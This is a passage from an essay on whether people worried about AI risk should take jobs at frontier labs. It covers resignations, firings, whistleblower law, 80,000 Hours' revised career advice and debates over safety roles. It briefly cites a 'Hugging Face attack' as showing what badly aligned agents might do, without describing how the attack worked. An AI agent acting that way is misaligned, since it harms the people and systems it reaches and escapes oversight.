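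The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), while Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued against its approach. The petition was hardly a protest, since so many bosses signed it and the signatories asked nothing of any employer. It mattered because it showed politicians how widely people in the industry shared the concern. By November Amodei could point to a White House accord that favoured closer outside evaluation of the labs, and to steps towards an incident hotline with China. These went some way towards what the signatories wanted, but were far from providing a means of slowing development.

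Jacob Coxon is the closest there is to a documented case of one capabilities employee having an effect. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he resigned and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. In *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), he said he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. Giving up that equity made it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing.

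Four days later Anthropic promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI the same day. Coxon may have affected the timing of Anthropic's promise, but a commitment of this kind probably takes more than four days to prepare. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei also gave two other reasons for acting: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly aligned agents might do.

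Dozens of members of Congress called for action, but *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) found no sign that House Republican leaders considered the matter urgent.

Whatever influence Coxon had came from resigning. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic, his last employer, compromise safety to beat its competitors, and she describes no attempt by him to change either lab from within. It is not obvious what he could have persuaded Anthropic of. Evan Hubinger, a safety lead there, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Many of Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic already had the concern that advisers in 2017 imagined an employee spreading. He objected to the race with other companies, which one more concerned colleague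 does little to stop.

### Dismissals at OpenAI and a defeat at Google

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, while it investigated the Hugging Face attack. Wang co-led work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Balesni was trying to get several companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning nobody can monitor.

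OpenAI said an investigation had found that Korbak and colleagues "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The researchers replied in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies that they had worked within the norms of the time and had not leaked to the press, and that OpenAI was writing its rules for such an investigation as it went along. They said the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also asked OpenAI to keep its promise on outside evaluators and to set out clearly how staff may work with other organisations.

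Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right. In November, OpenAI did announce agreements with METR and three other embedded assessors, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), but Altman had promised something similar before the firings. Balesni says he had understood that senior people at OpenAI supported his work with other companies, but he still lost his job.

David Robinson, who says he led the writing of safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned at about the same time. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) summarises his argument that OpenAI works by trial and error, which guarantees periodic failures, and that these failures grow as its systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it was continuing to improve its safety measures.

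At Google the dispute was about military use. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, alignment researcher Alex Turner describes trying to stop Google from signing an AI deal with the Pentagon. He tried to make the deal harder for Google to sign internally, made his case to chief scientist Jeff Dean over lunch, and messaged the chief executive. Senior managers insisted that Google would not give in. Google then signed the deal, and Turner left. A Google director also resigned over the company's Pentagon contracts (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*).

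Google's staff had won a similar fight in 2018. Thousands of them signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025, less than seven years later. The difference in numbers probably mattered, though so did a political climate in which refusing the Pentagon had more serious consequences than before.

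### Who the law protects

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of the labs, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter asking for the right to criticise their employers and to report concerns anonymously to boards and regulators. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, grants part of this. It requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and bars them from retaliating against a protected employee who reports a specific and substantial danger to public safety arising from a catastrophic risk.

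SB 53 defines the employees it protects narrowly, as people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Most engineers in capabilities roles would probably fall outside that definition. They would have to rely on older Californian law, which protects workers who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, but racing a competitor is not illegal. SB 53 also covers only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It would not protect an employee who posted concerns on X or spoke to an outside evaluator such as METR.

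### Missing cases

These cases probably make insiders look less effective than they are. People who resign in protest usually explain themselves in public, while an engineer who persuades a manager to allow another week of testing has no reason to publicize it and may have signed a confidentiality agreement. Outsiders tend to learn of internal victories only when somebody leaks them, as with the Slack messages behind Lovely (2026), *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*. We also can't observe how OpenAI would have behaved without safety staff. Leike's team may have failed to get its compute and still left the lab more careful than it would otherwise have been.

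Most of the people in these cases were executives or safety researchers, or acted alongside hundreds of colleagues. Coxon did work in a capabilities role, but he had an influence by leaving it. There is almost no evidence on whether an engineer can improve a lab by taking such a job and staying. Habryka gives second-hand reports of people who tried and failed, and no named person is known to have succeeded.

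## How the advice was revised, 2024 to 2026

On 9 May 2024, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI company?* still listed the "possibility of shaping the lab's approach to governance, security, and standards" as the last of three advantages at the top of the page. Later that month Leike and Sutskever resigned from OpenAI and the row over its exit agreements broke out. 80,000 Hours decided in May to revise the article because the previous year's events had made it more worried about people working at these companies. It published the new text on 30 August.

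High pay and prestige had replaced influence in the list of advantages. 80,000 Hours now thought that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason you take a role there", though influence could be a bonus for someone who planned to do good in other ways. It still liked the idea of employees acting as a company's conscience, especially at a smaller company, but warned that internal complaints, whistleblowing and resignations would often make no difference, or could backfire.

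The change matters most to people who plan to stay in capabilities roles. If they can't hope to influence the company, they have little justification for staying except a belief that the company itself does good, which is the main exception 80,000 Hours left in its advice.

### What the rewrite allows

In the May text, 80,000 Hours told readers to avoid a short list of jobs unless they felt "awesome" about the company, and stressed that many capabilities roles would do no harm. By August the list covered most jobs at a lab: research and engineering aimed at more powerful models, as well as product, design, communications, sales, HR and operations. 80,000 Hours now thought the overwhelming majority of roles probably sped up progress towards transformative AI.

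Anyone relying on the exception has to decide which company deserves that much trust. 80,000 Hours had refused to rank the labs in 2023 but now moved towards doing so. It called recent events at OpenAI grounds for concern and noted that Meta had not expressed concern about catastrophic risks. It also cited scores from AI Lab Watch, a website that rates companies' safety behaviour, which put Anthropic first, then OpenAI and DeepMind, with Meta and Microsoft far behind. It advised readers to look for sacrifices by the companies, such as large spending on safety, and to give less weight to what staff told them, since people who work at a company tend to believe in it. It expected commercial pressure to make the companies behave more alike, which would make the exception harder to use.

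80,000 Hours made a separate exception for safety roles. It thought alignment research, policies for releasing models safely and information security could all reduce risk, even at a company that was making things worse overall. Security is the clearest case, because it is better to prevent the theft of a lab's models even if the lab is reckless. The exception could also cover an operations job that helps a safety team work with the rest of the company.

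Like Expert 6, 80,000 Hours saw large differences within capabilities work. It thought scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power, probably did most to bring transformative AI closer. Post-training work, such as fine-tuning a finished model or building applications on it, seemed less likely to speed up progress, because the next generation of models would depend more on scale, data and better algorithms. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that good products attract investment, which pays for more scaling. The distinction became weaker about two weeks later, when OpenAI released o1, which got much of its skill at mathematics and programming from reinforcement learning after the initial training. An engineer who had chosen post-training as the less harmful option could soon have been helping to advance the most capable models.

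The advice on career capital changed less. 80,000 Hours still thought that, for many people, a lab job was some of the best preparation for work on AI safety. It quoted Expert 8's estimate that one more researcher makes little difference, but said it was wary of this kind of argument because people can use it to justify unethical actions. It told readers to try hard to get the same experience elsewhere, but did not rule out taking a slightly harmful job.

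Its safeguards were much like those Experts 4 and 10 had suggested: keep friends outside the company, have savings (the May version suggested enough for 6 to 12 months) and stay ready to quit. Pay at the labs often makes quitting harder by rewarding people for staying through the first few years. Employees should also notice if their job changes, because 80,000 Hours had heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing roles to try out for others. These precautions protect an employee's judgement but don't reduce how much the employee speeds up AI development before leaving.

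### Too permissive or too strict

Mowshowitz had attacked the older guidance on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*. He thought it reasonable to take a safety job at a lab after checking that it involved real safety work and would not turn into capabilities work. He also found it acceptable to work at Anthropic for someone who had investigated the company and would quit at once if asked to do something harmful. But he thought it "indefensible and insane" for someone who shared his view of the danger to help build the technology at OpenAI or DeepMind in order to gain career capital or be a good influence.

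He estimated that only hundreds of people, or perhaps the low thousands, were directly advancing the frontier in dangerous ways. If so, each recruit matters more than the comparison with 6,000 conference authors suggests. He said people who wanted experience could get it at almost any other company that builds things with AI, while contributing "orders of magnitude less" to the problem. He was also sceptical of career capital in general. He thought people with real skills could prove them by building things, and that years spent collecting credentials would change a person's mind and character.

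Wiblin, who was interviewing Mowshowitz, replied that some people whose advice 80,000 Hours normally trusts think it is insane not to take basically any role at a lab. He did not name them. The August rewrite moved closer to Mowshowitz's views on influence and acceleration, but he and 80,000 Hours still disagreed about career capital.

In a comment on the forum copy of 80,000 Hours' rewrite, a reader named JackM thought it should have said more about who would otherwise fill a capabilities role, since a safety-conscious engineer might cooperate more with the safety teams and raise concerns with leaders. If those benefits outweighed the harm from faster AI development, JackM argued, concerned people should apply for these jobs, and it could be more important for them to join OpenAI than Anthropic. This is nearly the opposite of the advice to work only for a company you trust. It makes sense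 if one employee can improve a careless lab, but JackM described the benefits only as possible and gave no example.

Another commenter, huw, doubted that influence could be a bonus at all. After representing about 100 colleagues in a pay dispute at a software company, huw was called into intimidating meetings over trivial remarks and refused a promotion, but couldn't prove that this was retaliation. After that, huw held back from speaking up for the rest of the job. This commenter thought that only strong-willed people who make it one of their main goals can change a company from inside. If that is right, people who treat influence as a bonus will tend to stop pursuing it once it starts to hurt their careers. 80,000 Hours had itself warned employees to be selective about which issues they raised, because speaking up could hurt their chances of advancement.

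*Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic* defends people who take these jobs against personal criticism, but that defense does not settle whether anyone should advise others to take them.

### The job board

On 3 July 2024, while 80,000 Hours was still revising its review, Raemon (2024) asked it to stop advertising OpenAI jobs altogether, in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*. Raemon's reasons included the missing compute, the exit agreements and the departure of two waves of alignment staff. Raemon doubted that someone inside OpenAI could improve things much. A few people with the right skills and a clear plan might still do good there, but Raemon objected that a job board reaches many people who have neither.

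Conor Barnes, who ran the board, replied within two hours. He too had lost confidence that OpenAI would put existential safety first, but he did not consider a listing an endorsement. Since the news about OpenAI, the board had listed only its information security and direct safety roles, a small percentage of the jobs the company advertised. Barnes thought these roles were still useful even if safety staff had little power and were a lower priority than capabilities work. The policy excluded ordinary capabilities roles at OpenAI, although two years earlier Niel Bowerman had defended listing some capabilities roles for the career capital.

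Raemon then asked how Barnes would recognise a job that was about safety in name only. One current advertisement for an alignment researcher asked for someone who wanted to "push the frontiers" of what language models can do. Raemon thought it 60% likely that the job was closer to capabilities work with a token mention of alignment. Barnes said he judged roles by the team's stated aims, and would reconsider if a team published no relevant safety research within about a year. Raemon objected that this meant trusting a company that had already broken its promise to provide compute. Barnes's test is fair, but it takes about a year, and by then the people who answered the advertisement will have been in the job for months.

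Other critics cared more about how the board presented the jobs. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* includes a complaint to 80,000 Hours that it listed OpenAI and Anthropic positions without warning applicants, and that some of them looked like lobbying or engineering support. A critic responding to *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, which announced a YouTube channel, asked 80,000 Hours to flag the risky roles or list them separately. The critic thought the advice had given the most ethically motivated people "a green light to go for the companies", when they might otherwise have accepted lower academic pay and become independent critics or government advisers. On this view, even a harmless lab job is a loss if it means that nobody does that outside work.

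### The argument over safety staff

By 2025 much of the argument was about whether safety staff should be inside the labs. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a forum post, argues against joining even for safety research. According to the post, most applicants will probably avoid being forced into capabilities work, but the vast majority of the labs' safety work "enables or excuses continued scaling" without solving the hard problems of alignment. This claim goes further than Mowshowitz and, if true, leaves little basis for the safety exception in the 80,000 Hours review.

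Neel Nanda, who leads a safety research team at Google DeepMind, had given part of an answer in the comments on 80,000 Hours' rewrite. He thought nearly all good safety work advances capabilities in some sense (an honest model, for example, is also more useful), so he would ask how much a project advances capabilities relative to safety. He also thought that safety research would matter only if the labs used it, and that researchers learn from seeing their methods used in real products. His argument supports safety roles, including ones that speed up the lab somewhat, but not work whose main effect is to make models more powerful.

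In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris imagines a company that takes misalignment much less seriously than it should but employs about ten people who do care. He thinks they could substantially reduce the risk if they were thoughtful and worked hard on a minimal budget, and that people outside could help by doing research the ten could use. The ten work on safety and don't need to win over the rest of the company, so his case doesn't depend on changing its culture.

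80,000 Hours has since added Shlegeris's post to the reading list on its review. It also added Joe Carlsmith's essay on leaving Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) for Anthropic, and podcast interviews with Nanda and Karnofsky. The list still includes the interview with Mowshowitz.

### Benjamin Todd's advice in 2026

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, published a rewritten edition of its careers book in May 2026. When asked about lab jobs on *Your Biggest Lever*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he began by saying that it's complicated. He thought the labs were among the best places for technical safety research, partly because staff there can make sure the results are used. He also would not entirely rule out helping a more safety-conscious company to win, which was the closest he came to defending capabilities roles.

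He was much more doubtful about reforming a careless company. He said that most people who disagree with a company's mission last only a couple of years, and that most "can't actually hack" joining a reckless one to improve it. He thought they should choose a company that already has a good culture. In his view, only a "very unusual type of person" should consider reform from within, which Wiblin had suggested to readers in 2017. But he also thought it would be frightening if no one at the top labs worried about safety.

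Todd also asked people to question their motives, since it is convenient to conclude that the most useful job happens to be at a famous, fast-growing company that pays very well. He suggested cultivating friends who will challenge them, and writing down in advance what they will do if certain things happen. He thought much of the disagreement came from people's different estimates of the chance of catastrophe. People who think alignment research is hopeless want an indefinite pause and see a lab job as useless or harmful, while those who think AI is coming anyway and will probably turn out well tend to be keener on working inside the labs.

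### Less time for career capital to pay off

80,000 Hours has narrowed its focus to AGI because it thinks AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Todd described three possibilities. AI systems could become able to do AI research within a couple of years, they could reach that point in the early 2030s, or progress could hit a plateau that could last decades. The less time there is before AGI, the less worthwhile it is to build career capital. Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that people should still plan for about five or ten years, because a year spent becoming 20% more productive makes up for the lost work in about five years.

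The same arithmetic applies to a capabilities job taken as training. Suppose you could start safety work today but spend two years in a capabilities role first. To get as much safety work done over ten years, you would have to be 25% more productive in the remaining eight; over five years, you would have to be about 67% more productive in the remaining three. Neither figure includes any harm from accelerating capabilities.

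Some people can do little about AI risk yet, so they lose less by waiting. Todd guessed on the 80,000 Hours podcast that someone who has spent ten years rising in government could have 10 or even 100 times as much ability to help as a new graduate. A student might therefore do better to prepare for the slower scenarios, even at the risk of being too late.

Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September 2026 and led 26% of its AI research and development in August. Any effect on the value of a lab job is an inference from these figures. If Claude does much of the work that new engineers used to learn from, the job may teach them less, and their skills may go out of date sooner. Each additional engineer may also speed up the lab less. A lab that needs its staff less also has less reason to listen to them. OpenAI's employees got Altman back in 2023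 by threatening to quit, which worked because the company could not function without them. That threat would be weaker if AI could do most of their work.

80,000 Hours gives staff at frontier companies a similar warning in *What should you do next?*, a page accompanying its video about OpenAI, saying that their influence "may disappear soon". It gives three examples from OpenAI. One is current staff whose concerns about the company's political activities led it to make clarifications and commitments. The other two are Jade Leung and Kokotajlo, who had both worked on governance or policy, and here 80,000 Hours cites what they did after leaving. Leung became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Kokotajlo co-wrote the *AI 2027* forecast.

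By contrast, Todd told 80,000 Hours that as AI takes over more of AI research, the remaining human part becomes more valuable because everything else has to wait for it. Engineers were already saying they felt busier because each now had to review the work of many AI agents. If he is right, a good engineer adds more than in the past, so the lab has more reason to keep them happy and they would have a better chance of being heard. But their work would also speed up the lab more, which would give people who fear acceleration a stronger reason to stay out of capabilities roles.

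### Access without joining the lab

80,000 Hours recommended alternatives in 2024 such as government institutes, universities and non-profit evaluators like METR and Apollo Research. It conceded that people inside a lab often had better models, more computing power and more information. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised outside assessors staff-like access, which narrows the gap. An engineer working for an assessor can now examine a lab closely without helping to train its models. It is too early to know whether assessors will change how the labs behave.

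80,000 Hours warned that independent evaluators might be wary of applicants who still had a financial stake in a lab, so taking a lab job first could make this route harder. The evaluators also need many of the same people as the labs. In May 2026 Todd told 80,000 Hours that METR had about 30 projects it wanted to run but only enough staff for one or two in the next quarter. It needed technical people who could earn huge salaries in capabilities work.
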